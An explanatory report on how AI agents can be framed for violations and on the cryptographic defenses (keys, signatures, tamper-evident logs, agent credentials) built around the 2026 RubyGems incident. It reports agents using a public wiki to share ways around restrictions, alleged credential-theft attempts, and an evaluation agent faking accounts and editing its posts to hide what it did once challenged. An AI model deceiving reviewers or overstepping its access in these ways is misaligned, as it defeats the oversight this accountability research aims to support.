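# Cryptographic provenance and agent identity as defenses against false attribution of AI actions

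## False attribution of AI actions and how blame is assigned today

False attribution, or framing, means causing observers to blame a violation on a party that did not commit it. With AI, that party is either an agent (a running system that connects a model to software through which it uses accounts, tools or machines) or the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it. People may respond to a violation by banning the agent, sanctioning its operator, retaliating, or deciding that they no longer owe any restraint. An outsider who wants one of these outcomes can try to cause it by breaking a rule in the agent's name. The technical defenses come mostly from cryptography: keys that identify an agent, signed records of its actions, logs that expose later tampering, and marks of origin in text, images and files. When researchers attributed a large attack to a particular company's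 agents in September 2026, their evidence included none of these.

### The RubyGems attribution

RubyGems is the public registry where Ruby programmers download reusable code packages. On 11 and 12 May 2026, newly opened accounts flooded it with more than 2,000 packages, and its maintainers closed registration for about four days. Nobody knew at the time who was responsible, according to The Hacker News' *RubyGems Suspends New Signups After Hundreds of Malicious Packages Are Uploaded* (2026). In *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, Edwards (2026) found that many of the packages held copies of public meeting pages from three London councils, but left open whether they were spam, a trial worm, a scraper using the registry as storage or a deliberate test of registry abuse.

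Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) blamed OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They worked from the public packages and conversations with the registry's staff, and had no access to OpenAI's internal records. All three had also worked on a report about DseWiki, published a week earlier. DseWiki was a dormant German-language wiki for developers that AI agents had turned into a message board for swapping answers to timed web-research tasks. The three based their case against OpenAI on names, writing style and similarity to the wiki agents. To judge whether someone might have framed OpenAI, an observer has to consider how hard it would have been for someone else to produce each clue.

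The package names and author details could easily have been faked. Hundreds of packages, though fewer than half, had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a Gmail address beginning with "openaixyz". Kitts and colleagues took this as agents identifying themselves, and there was a precedent, since about half of the names on the wiki suggested a tie to OpenAI, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions*. But whoever uploads a package chooses its name and fills in the author field, and anyone can register an unused email address. An impostor would also think of copying these details first.

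Style is nearly as easy to fake. The researchers ran a sample of packages through Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, which rated them entirely AI-generated. They noted that this pointed to AI agents but not specifically to OpenAI's. That is correct, since anyone can have a commercial model write the code. Style can also mislead by suggesting a human author. In May, Edwards took one detail of a script as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship" and the use of several account credentials as a deliberate strategy. His analysis named no AI developer.

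Similarity to the wiki agents was a better clue, though it was uneven. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the agents behind a later batch of 83 packages, uploaded on 18 June, had accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. To fake that match, an impostor would have needed to know which files to fetch, which was possible because the wiki was public. But Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents only began posting lists of links there on 24 May, and that their activity surged on 16 June. The impostor would have had to find an obscure wiki within those few weeks, guess whose agents were writing on it, and imitate them more than two months before anyone publicly made the connection.

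The exact match does not extend to the May flood of packages. Those packages targeted different files, mostly local government data, which the researchers called similar in character to the wiki agents' targets. The researchers also noted that 1,397 packages mentioned the page-retrieval service that the wiki agents had used heavily, and that many mentioned example.com, a domain reserved for use in examples. The May flood came before the link lists appeared on DseWiki, so nobody could have copied from those lists. Coincidence is a more serious concern than copying, because anyone can use either address, and another developer's agents, given a similar research task, might have left much the same traces without any intent to frame anybody.

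This kind of clue also loses its value once investigators publish it. The wiki researchers released their data in September, so anyone who wants to imitate those agents can now download a record of what they did.

The comparison also depended on knowing whose agents had used the wiki. There too, the evidence included names that the agents chose for themselves, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, a Russian-language article drawing on Reuters. Many other customers rent servers from Azure, and an IP address identifies the machine that sent a request but doesn't show who was using it. The wiki was a firm point of comparison because OpenAI acknowledged that the agents there were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed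 attack on RubyGems*, a commentary that takes its title from the researchers' report, mentioned that acknowledgement and judged the behavioural overlap the most convincing of the three clues.

An admission also settled the RubyGems case. After the researchers published, OpenAI stated that "our agents used the RubyGems platform to access the internet" for benign tasks, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. RubyGems had its own server records and had run its own investigation, but said that it could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages. Outsiders could only make a good circumstantial case, whereas OpenAI could review the agents' activity on its own systems. Its statement was credible partly because it went against the company's interests. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had already had to answer for the wiki and for a July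 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI admitted less than the headlines suggested. It acknowledged that its agents had used the platform, but did not say that they had written every package. The quoted statement also does not address the researchers' claim that the agents tried to steal other users' credentials. RubyGems found no evidence that any such attempt succeeded. If an impostor had added a few dozen packages to those the agents uploaded, OpenAI would have been blamed for them too. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* went further and attributed the accusation to RubyGems, which had declined to make it.

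If OpenAI had denied involvement, nobody outside the company could have told whether the denial was true. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers understood that OpenAI had never told RubyGems of its part in the attack. Willison suggested that either OpenAI could not find the episode in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to contact the registry. If OpenAI could not find the episode, an honest and innocent operator with logs of that quality might have been just as unable to prove its innocence.

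### Four roles

Disputes of this kind have up to four parties. The accused is the agent together with its operator, because an agent can hardly answer a charge on its own and the operator usually holds the records. The observer has to judge what happened and perhaps respond, and may be a platform deciding on a ban, a regulator, a rival developer, a government, or independent researchers such as Kitts and colleagues. The impostor commits the violation and makes it look like the accused's work. The witness, if there is one, is a party that the accused does not control and that has its own account of the events, such as a registry that logs uploads, a payment company, or a cloud provider.

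In the RubyGems case, no impostor turned out to be behind the traffic, or at least most of it, but the observers had to consider the possibility because their evidence could not rule it out. RubyGems was both a witness and a victim, which is common, so the best independent record of an incident may belong to someone with a grievance.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows why the witness should be a separate role. According to a legal commentary carried by Mondaq, an agent in one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations created false accounts to make its work appear independently supported. When a human reviewer challenged it, the agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Because the accused agent was also altering the evidence, the records that mattered were those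 it could not change. The commentary adds that several agents could reuse credentials left behind by earlier ones, in which case even a genuine credential does not identify the agent that acted. It also says the records of this and two similar incidents are spread across parties with different interests in how they are interpreted.

### Framing and denial

Repudiation, in which a party that acted denies having acted, is the reverse of false attribution. Both are easier when it is unclear who acted. If five people share the password to an account and one of them misuses it, that person can let suspicion fall on another and can accurately point out that any of the others might have done it. An innocent suspect would have the same defense.

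Better evidence can reduce both problems, but not always together. A service that keeps a private log of its visitors can use it to answer a customer who falsely denies placing an order. But the service could also write a false entry against a customer who ordered nothing, so the log does little to protect customers from being framed by the service itself. If an operator accepts responsibility for everything done with its agent's key, it can't easily deny the agent's actions, but a thief who takes the key can do the operator more damage than before. Any defense should therefore be checked against both problems, including who could have produced the evidence. Observers can also misattribute actions when no impostor is involved, as they would have if the May packages had come from another developer's research agents.

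### Why responses to violations invite staging

Rules generally authorise a response to violations. A platform's terms allow it to ban an agent that attacks other users. Two developers might agree to hold back risky systems, with each free to release its own if the other does. These provisions are meant to deter the parties they bind, but they also let outsiders trigger the response by making it look as though one of those parties has broken the rules. States have long used false-flag operations in this way.

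The incentive is easy to write down. Let *b* be what the response is worth to the impostor, *p* the probability that observers blame the accused, *c* the cost of staging the violation, *q* the probability that observers catch the impostor, and *d* the penalty that follows. Staging pays when

*p* × *b* > *c* + *q* × *d*.

With evidence like that in the RubyGems case, *c* is very small, because framing takes only a few free accounts and three letters in a name. Harsher or more automatic responses raise *b*, so a rule meant to deter violators can make framing more attractive. Signatures and certificates mainly raise *c* and lower *p*, since an impostor must then steal or forge something that careful observers will check. Independent records can raise *q*. Observers can also lower *p* by demanding more proof before they act, but they will then let more real violators go.

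The impostor may be a party to the dispute. In the agreement between two developers, the one that regrets having held back would gain if the other appeared to violate it, whether it staged the violation or merely found it convenient to believe in one. An observer's interest in the verdict is therefore relevant to how much weight that observer's judgment deserves.

### Impersonation in ordinary web traffic

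Impersonating AI agents is already routine, though mostly for mundane reasons. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports figures from Cequence, a company that sells bot detection. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that used the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The visits came from an operation testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. There were about one and a half times as many of them as all the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week.

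The ratio compares one attack on one site with a vendor's sample of real agents, so it does not mean that most traffic claiming to be an agent is fake. Cequence itself decided which visits were genuine, and it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The attackers presumably wanted to get past the site's defenses more than they wanted to harm the agent's developer. Still, a marketplace that judged by the name would have blamed the wrong company hundreds of thousands of times. The attackers could use the name because web software describes itself in a line of text sent with each request, and the basic protocol of the web does not check whether the description is true.

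Cequence also reported the opposite case, in which automated traffic posed as an ordinary desktop browser. The traffic began to appear at a telecom carrier soon after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, and within three weeks it had grown from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. A browser update exposed the disguise, because the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while the share of this traffic using it went from almost none to around 98% in 48 hours. That speed supports the conclusion that a single operator updated a whole fleet, but the update pattern alone cannot identify the operator.

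### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

To do better than a name, an observer needs a mark that the accused can make and an impostor cannot. Four ideas supply it.

A hash is a short value of fixed length computed from a file of any size. Edwards published hashes of two scripts from the RubyGems campaign so that others could recognise the scripts. One hash is a 64-character value beginning 239440c8, computed with a function called SHA-256. Anyone who applies SHA-256 to an identical copy of that script will get the same value. Changing one letter of the script produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two people whose hashes match can therefore be confident that they have the same file, but the hash doesn't show who wrote it.

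RubyGems accepts uploads that come with an API key, a secret string belonging to an account. Using the key exposes it, because the uploader sends it to the registry each time. Edwards also found such keys written into the scripts, where any reader could have copied one and published under the same account while the key still worked.

A key pair avoids this. It consists of two mathematically related values, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares with everyone. A digital signature is computed from a message and the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only a holder of the private key can feasibly produce it.

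A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how signing works. Suppose an agent asks a registry to publish version 1.0 of a package, and the hash of its request is 4. The agent's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To sign, the agent raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The registry needs only the public key to check it. It raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This equals the hash, so the registry accepts the request. If someone had changed the request to version 1.1 in transit, and its hash had become 5, the registry would still have calculated 4 from the signature and rejected the request because the numbers didn't match. A forger could work out a private key this small by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers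 of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor with known methods on existing computers.

The registry still has to know whose public key it is using, because an impostor can generate a valid key pair and label it "oai". A certificate addresses this by stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. It is signed by an issuer the observer already trusts, and the observer relies on that issuer to have checked the party's identity before signing. If the issuer checks nothing, the certificate is about as weak as evidence of identity as the author field of a package.

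If the packages of May 2026 had carried signatures matching a certificate in OpenAI's name, observers could have tied them to a holder of OpenAI's key without waiting for the company to comment, and an impostor would have had to steal that key. Unsigned packages would have stayed just as ambiguous, because observers can't tell an agent that leaves off its signature, by design or by accident, from a stranger who never had one.

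## What it means for a system to protect the innocent from blame

A valid signature protects an innocent party only if observers also follow rules that keep false evidence from counting. Researchers in distributed computing and cryptography worked out what such rules must achieve well before the question arose for AI agents. They hold that a system should identify parties that break its rules and should never produce proof against a party that follows them.

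### The two guarantees of PeerReview

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose computers, or nodes, belong to organisations that may not trust each other. A node is correct if it follows the agreed protocol and faulty if it does not, whether because of a bug, a break-in or tampering by its owner. One node exposes another when it holds proof that the other misbehaved. Ideally, all correct nodes would expose every faulty node (completeness) and never expose a correct one (accuracy).

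Ideal completeness is out of reach, because nodes can judge each other only by the messages they receive. They can't tell if a weather station has reported a light breeze as a gale, or if two faulty nodes have exchanged a forbidden message and concealed it. PeerReview therefore covers only faults that affect a correct node, directly or through a chain of messages. After any such fault, every correct node will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one faulty node involved. Haeberlen and colleagues barely weakened accuracy. No correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects one forever.

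Large networks can reduce the work of checking by giving up a little completeness, without giving up accuracy. PeerReview assigns each node a set of other nodes, called witnesses, to check its records. In a network of 1,000 nodes with at most a tenth faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses to guarantee an honest check. With only nine, chosen at random, the chance that all nine are faulty is about one in a billion for any given node, or one in a million that it happens anywhere in the network. Even then, a faulty node may escape, but the witnesses still can't convict an innocent one. Putting accuracy ahead of completeness matters most where punishment is automatic. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) explains that some blockchains confiscate a deposit from participants whom the evidence identifies as cheats. False evidence would therefore cost an innocent participant money.

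### A request between two nodes

Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the system with a toy protocol in which each node has 10 units of storage to lend. Suppose node A asks node B for 5 units. A first writes the request into its own log, then computes a hash that covers the new entry and, through the previous hash, everything logged before it. A signs this hash and sends it with the request. The signed hash, called an authenticator, commits A to the contents of its log up to that point.

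B checks the signature and discards the request if the check fails. Otherwise, B logs the request with A's authenticator and returns an acknowledgement containing B's own authenticator. A can now prove that B logged the request, and B can prove that A logged sending it. When B grants the 5 units, they repeat the exchange with their roles reversed.

A can't frame B by logging a false claim that B granted 8 units when only 5 were left, because an entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator, and A can't sign as B. If B did send that grant and deleted the entry from its own log to deny it, the log would no longer match the authenticator that A holds, and the mismatch would be proof against B.

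B could also keep two logs. With only 10 units in stock, it might grant 5 to A and 8 to a third node, C, and show each a log that omits the other's grant. To prevent this, A and C forward B's authenticators to B's witnesses, who ask B for a single log that matches all the authenticators, which B can't produce.

The witnesses then audit B by replay. They start a clean copy of B's software from a saved state, feed it the inputs in B's log and compare what it sends with what B sent. If B granted 8 units with only 5 left, the clean copy will hold the request back, and the outputs will differ. Any other node can repeat the replay, so a dishonest witness can't frame B by announcing a false result.

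B may not answer. A can't tell whether B is refusing, has crashed or has a slow connection, so it passes the unanswered request to the witnesses. They forward it to B and mark B as suspected if it doesn't reply. Correct nodes can refuse to interact with B while the suspicion lasts, but an innocent B can end it at any time by acknowledging the request. Exposure is permanent, because the proof remains checkable even after B has discarded its old log entries.

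An outsider could therefore bring B under suspicion by cutting its network connection. The accuracy guarantee rules out only permanent suspicion, and it assumes that a message sent repeatedly eventually gets through. None of PeerReview's guarantees supports retaliating against a party that is only suspected.

### Judges and verdicts

PeerReview treats every visible departure from the protocol as a fault. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, instead defined accountability in terms of the goal a protocol is meant to achieve, such as a correct election result. A judge examines the evidence and issues verdicts, which must be fair and complete. Fairness means that the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol. Completeness means that when the goal fails, the judge blames the parties specified by a policy chosen for that protocol. They tested the definition on protocols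 for contract signing, voting and auctions, found one of the protocols unusable in practice, and proposed a repair.

Verdicts can be more or less specific. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write them as logical formulas, for example "A1 misbehaved, and so did A2 or A3". A verdict is fair if the formula is true. The strongest verdicts name individuals, and weaker ones name a group that contains at least one culprit. Before OpenAI commented on the RubyGems packages, the evidence could support little more than a group verdict that the culprit was OpenAI's agents, another developer's agents, or an impostor. A platform that banned OpenAI's agents at that point would have been acting as if it had an individual verdict.

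Graf and colleagues also distinguish judges by what they can see. A public judge uses only public information, so anyone can repeat its reasoning. A local judge is a participant that can also use its own private records. Those records may reveal more, but the judge may lie about them. A mandated judge is an outside auditor, and the participants show it evidence they can't publish. RubyGems was in the position of a local judge, and that case had no mandated judge.

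### Culprits that no judge can identify

Neither definition guarantees that a judge will identify everyone who is responsible. *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) proves that no judge can under realistic assumptions. It counts a group of parties as responsible if its members' deviations from the protocol would have caused the violation even if everyone else had followed it, and if no smaller group within it would have been enough. This is narrower than legal blame, which also depends on intent and on what a party could foresee.

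The proof uses a case of provocation. Party A has decided to break a rule only if B sends it the message "go". B privately sends "go", and A breaks the rule. Both are responsible, because the violation required both of them. But a judge who can't see the private message sees the same thing as if A had acted alone, so no single verdict is correct in both situations. The problem arises whenever parties who make their own decisions can talk in private. Earlier researchers missed it because their models had one adversary controlling all the dishonest parties, so none of those parties could provoke another.

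AI agents can talk where nobody is watching, as they did on DseWiki. A judge who had only the agents' official message logs would have missed those exchanges.

The impossibility result mostly benefits guilty parties. In the provocation case, a judge who settles for the simplest explanation will name A, which did break the rule, and overlook B. Künnemann and colleagues show that, for suitable definitions of "simplest", such a judge never names a party that followed the protocol. But a named party may have departed from the protocol in a way unrelated to the violation. For instance, the guarantee would not cover an agent that skipped a required logging step.

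They also describe a dispute that no judge can settle. S sends a value to A, and both then report it to a trusted third party that didn't see the original message. If the reports differ, either S reported something other than what it sent or A altered its report to blame S, and the judge can fairly conclude only that one of them is at fault. If S had to sign the value, an honest A could clear itself by showing the signature, which is why PeerReview requires an authenticator for every received message. If A claims instead that nothing arrived, S's signature doesn't help, and the judge faces the problem of silence again.

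### Non-frameability as a game

Cryptographers have a stricter test, developed for group signatures. A group signature shows that a member of a group signed a message, but not which member. One authority, the issuer, admits members, and another, the opener, can later identify the signer and give a proof that anyone can check. Either authority might want to pin a signature on the wrong member. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) gives a formal model for groups that members can join over time. *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures*, by Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues, restates as a game the model's requirement of non-frameability, which protects members from such false attribution.

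The adversary begins with the secret keys of both the issuer and the opener. It may take over any other member, rewrite the membership register, and have the accused member, *i*, sign messages of its choice. At the end it presents a message *m*, a signature, and a proof that *i* signed *m*. It wins if all of these hold:

- the signature is valid and the judge accepts the proof
- the adversary never obtained the secret keys of *i*
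- the adversary never had *i* sign *m*.

The scheme is non-frameable if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible probability of winning. "Negligible" means falling faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as the key length *k* grows. A scheme whose judge rejected every proof would pass this test, so the model separately requires the judge to accept proofs about honestly made signatures.

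The second and third conditions matter a great deal for AI agents. An adversary does not win the game by stealing the agent's key or by tricking the agent into signing *m*, perhaps with instructions hidden in a web page. In both cases the operator faces valid evidence of something an attacker caused, yet the scheme still meets the definition of non-frameability.

Sakai and colleagues found a further gap in the game, which protects honest members from false proofs but does not stop a dishonest member from claiming somebody else's signature. The most efficient scheme of the time allowed such claims, so a guilty signer could persuade or intimidate another member into taking the blame. They call this proxy confession, and it means that a confession can be false even though it hurts the confessor.

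*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a national agent-identity system for China, adopts the term to mean that nobody should be able to frame a person for an agent's action that the person did not authorise. The protection comes mainly from the step in which a government identity service links the person to the agent. Two agencies keep separate logs, which do not form a single trail that an auditor could follow from end to end. The design relies on the identity service being honest, so its guarantee is weaker than the one in the group-signature game, where the adversary has the issuer's key.

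### What carries over to AI agents

Signed messages and log commitments work for AI agents much as they do for PeerReview's nodes. The harness, the software that calls the model and carries out its tool calls, can sign and log each step. Replay does not carry over, because PeerReview requires a correct node to be deterministic, always producing the same outputs from the same inputs. *VET Your Agent* (2025) defines the core of an agent as a probabilistic function, since a language model normally chooses each word by weighted chance. An honest agent might well issue a different command if an auditor reran it on the same inputs. Treating that difference as proof of tampering would blame innocent agents and violate the accuracy guarantee.

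One way around this is to treat the model's response as a recorded input, as *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) does. An auditor can then replay everything except the model. But the response is now in the same position as the weather station reading. If an operator writes a false response into the log, the replay will still succeed, because the rest of the software reacts correctly to it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, uses a looser form of replay. It reconstructs a run under controlled conditions and compares its structure with that of another run. This is useful for an investigation, but because the system is probabilistic, a difference in structure between two runs doesn't prove wrongdoing.

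Even with exact replay, the harder problem of defining correct behaviour would remain. PeerReview defines it with a clean copy of the software, so a node that matches the copy is innocent. No such program exists for a rule like "do not use other people's credentials", and an unmodified model can break that rule. An exact replay would then reproduce the violation and strengthen the case against the agent.

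*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) defines "agent nonrepudiation" for a chosen set of actions that the system must account for, such as tool calls, file writes and messages. For each action, the record must establish which agent acted, what its inputs and outputs were, and where the action came in the session. Nobody, including the agent and its operator, must be able to deny or change any of this later without a checker noticing. The guarantee covers what the system logged at the time and doesn't depend on re-running the agent, because, as Keita and Homan note, agents' outputs are not exactly reproducible.

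They also require that no such action take effect before its log entry exists. In their own tool, K-Veritas, code at the point where the agent calls its tools writes the entry first, and a separate service signs the finished log with a key the operator doesn't hold. Telling the agent to keep its own log would not qualify, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry.

This definition requires an entry for every action, but it doesn't rule out entries for actions that never happened. Someone who controlled the machine could make the recorder log an upload that the agent never made. The signing service receives only hashes, so it would still sign that log. Keita and Homan acknowledge that recording software can't withstand an attacker who controls the operating system underneath it. They present this mainly as a way for operators to fake good results, but the same access would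 let an intruder fake a violation.

Agents also lack the second log that PeerReview gets from the other side of every message. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, and gives an example in which the agent's log contains three emails but a gateway that all its mail must pass through recorded four. Without the gateway, an auditor would have no reason to think the log was incomplete. The gateway can also help the accused, because an email that appears in the agent's log but never passed through the gateway was probably made up.

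### Strong against denial, weak against framing

Suppose a company hosts AI agents for other firms and keeps every agent's private key in its own signing service. When an agent uploads a package, the service signs the request and the registry checks the signature. One customer's agent uploads a malicious package, and the customer denies it. The denial fails because the signature is valid and the contract makes the customer responsible for anything signed with that key. Later, an employee of the hosting company writes another malicious package and has the service sign the upload with the same key. The customer denies this too, this time truthfully, but the registry has the same evidence as before and the denial fails for the same reason.

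*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that deal with each other across organisations, has a similar structure. A kernel, the trusted software on which the agent runs, holds the agent's key and signs for it, so an attacker who manipulates the agent can't make it reveal the key. But *InterSAGE* concludes that if the signature and the certificates behind it are valid, the named agent performed the action, and that the agent can deny this only by claiming that someone compromised the kernel. Others can weigh that claim against records of how well the kernel protects its keys. An innocent customer whose kernel belongs to a hosting company would have to show that something went wrong on a machine it doesn't control.

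According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a participant that signs a record of its agents' actions commits itself to the record's accuracy, but the signature does not prove that the actions happened. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a further distinction that matters when the accused is the principal, the person on whose authority the agent acted. Cryptography can reliably show that the holder of a key signed something, but whether that person understood and intended the particular action remains an open problem, because the model's own reasoning comes between the task the person approved and the command the agent ran.

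If the customer had kept the key on its own hardware and required it for every upload, the hosting company's employee could not have signed the second package without stealing the key. The signature on the first package would have been just as hard to deny.

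## Keys, delegation and attestation as proof of which agent acted

A signature identifies whoever holds a particular key. An observer can use it to blame an agent only if somebody has already decided what the key stands for, and that decision determines where the blame falls. The key could stand for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the harness, the operator's instructions, or a particular running copy, or instance, of all three. It could also stand for the operator.

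### What a key can stand for

Suppose a firm runs 200 copies of a purchasing agent built with a model and a harness from outside suppliers. Copy 17 places an order that has a valid signature but breaks a marketplace's rules.

| What the key stands for | What the signature points to | Who else comes under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any copy of the model, whoever runs it | The developer and its other customers |
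| Harness | Any installation of that software | Other firms that use it |
| Instructions | Any copy with the same configuration | The other 199 copies |
| Running instance | Copy 17 | Nobody, unless someone misused its key |
| Operator | The firm | The firm's other agents and its staff |

An operator's key is enough for a marketplace to decide whom to fine, since the operator answers for all its agents. It doesn't help the marketplace ban one copy of an agent and leave the rest alone. A key for the model would cast suspicion on companies that use the same model but had nothing to do with a disputed order. Model weights are also a poor basis for a key because anyone with a copy of the file can compute the same hash.

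Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, draw similar distinctions and add delegated identity, meaning permission from a person or organisation. They note that thousands of instances may share one configuration, and that a credential for an instance shows which process is running but doesn't guarantee what it will do next. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, requires two instances of the same agent to have different identities. He objects that OAuth, the standard way for software to get permission to use someone's account, identifies only the registered application. Nobody can tell from its logs which agent inside that application acted, and revoking access cuts off all of them. In the example, revoking copy 17's access would also cut off the other 199 copies.

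*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that combines a hash of the model, a profile of the agent's behaviour, a key pair and a signed link to a responsible person. The profile should catch an operator who registers one model and secretly runs another. It is weaker evidence of who acted, as style was in the RubyGems case, because an impostor could run another copy of the same agent, which would behave in much the same way. The scheme also leaves out trusted hardware so that it works on ordinary machines, but without that hardware nothing directly proves which weights produced a particular action.

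### Issuing a credential to one instance

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), on identity for running programs, or workloads. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., July 2026) describes how to treat an agent as a workload and identify it with existing standards. It calls the result an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The contributors work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta.

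The purchasing firm would start with enrolment. It sets up an issuer whose public key the marketplace trusts, and configures it to recognise a genuine purchasing agent, perhaps by its software version and the cloud account it runs in. When copy 17 starts, it generates a key pair and sends the issuer the public key. The issuer checks the copy and its environment, which Kasselman and colleagues call posture assessment. If the copy passes, the issuer signs a credential containing the public key, an expiry time and an identifier such as "purchaser-17".

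How much this credential proves depends on what the issuer checked. Kasselman and colleagues let each operator choose the evidence, which can range from hardware measurements to the operator's own assertion. A marketplace that sees only a valid credential may not know whether the issuer examined the software or relied on the firm's assertion.

Kasselman and colleagues require every credential to expire and recommend a short lifetime, so suppose this one lasts an hour. Before it expires, the issuer repeats the check and issues another. SPIFFE, a workload identity standard that many companies use, can also replace the key pair each time, so a thief who copied the old private key would have little time to use it.

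A credential contains no secret, so copying it is not enough to impersonate copy 17. Under IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), the workload must also prove that it holds the matching private key. One method is to send a signed proof token with each request, containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the credential. The marketplace checks the issuer's signature on the credential, then uses the public key inside it to check the token. It also confirms that the token was meant for the marketplace, has not expired and has a number it hasn't seen before, which lets it detect a token that someone has intercepted and sent again.

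The method of proof matters if the marketplace later has to convince somebody else that a particular agent placed an order. With mutual TLS, a common form of encrypted connection, each side proves during setup that it holds its private key. The marketplace can then be confident that it is talking to copy 17. But the two sides then share the keys that protect their messages, so the marketplace could have written any of the messages itself. A recording of the session therefore wouldn't prove to a court or a regulator that copy 17 placed the order. Encrypted connections also often end at a proxy, a server that passes requests on, so the marketplace's own software may see only the proxy's identity.

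Signing the request itself avoids both problems. The WIMSE drafts include a method for signing HTTP requests that covers a hash of the content, so if someone changes the quantity from 10 to 1,000, the signature no longer matches. But Kasselman and colleagues caution that signing a request's path does not cover the server's name. Unless the agent signs that too, someone who obtains a genuine order might send it to a different marketplace, where it would look like a second order from copy 17.

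Short-lived credentials also make old evidence harder to use. If the marketplace investigates the order six months later, copy 17 will have replaced its key many times, so the marketplace needs to have kept the signed request and the credential that was valid when it was signed. It may also need records from the issuer, which in this example belongs to the accused, to find out which process "purchaser-17" was.

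### Bearer tokens and shared accounts

A bearer token grants access to whoever presents it. The API keys in the RubyGems case were bearer tokens. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, because they usually last a long time and are not tied to any particular agent. Switching to a modern standard such as SPIFFE doesn't automatically solve the problem, since one of its three credential formats is itself a bearer token, though a short-lived one.

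Shared keys are still common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. If twelve agents use one key, a service's log can show only that one of the twelve, or someone else with a copy of the key, acted. When an agent logs in with an employee's password, the log records the employee's name, and the employee then has to show that the agent did it.

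Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model credentials, for the same reason that *InterSAGE* has the kernel hold the agent's key. Hidden instructions in a web page might still cause the model to request a harmful action, which the harness would then sign.

Agents often can't identify the services they use either. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside software. He reports that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against repeated messages. The count is his own, supports his own proposal, and covers only servers listed in an index. If it is roughly right, an agent usually can't tell a genuine tool from a fake one, or later prove which one gave it a false answer.

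### Signed requests on the open web

Company-run issuers work well between parties who have agreed to trust each other. A website visited by thousands of unfamiliar agents has no such agreement with them and mostly relies on the names they give. Web Bot Auth, another IETF project, replaces the name with a signature. The operator publishes its public keys at a fixed location on its own domain. The agent signs each request and adds a Signature-Agent header that gives the keys' location. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) specifies the format.

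Signatures would have exposed the password-testing operation that used an AI agent's name, because the attackers could not have signed with the developer's key. They wouldn't have helped the telecom carrier, because a visitor that claims to be human has no reason to sign anything.

A valid signature ties the request to a domain, but the website still has to know who owns that domain, because an impostor can register a similar name and publish keys there. The key also usually identifies the operator, as described in the glossary entry *Web Bot Auth*, so the website may not learn which of the operator's agents visited.

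Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, already checks these signatures. According to the guide *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare does not check nonces, the unique numbers that reveal a repeated request, and instead recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. A proxy that saw a signed request could therefore send it again within that minute. The signature would still prove that the agent made the request once, but 50 identical log entries would be poor evidence that it made the request 50 times.

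### On whose authority the agent acted

Knowing that copy 17 placed the order doesn't establish whether the firm wanted it, one employee asked for it, or another agent passed on the task. Delegation records are supposed to establish this by linking the agent to its principal.

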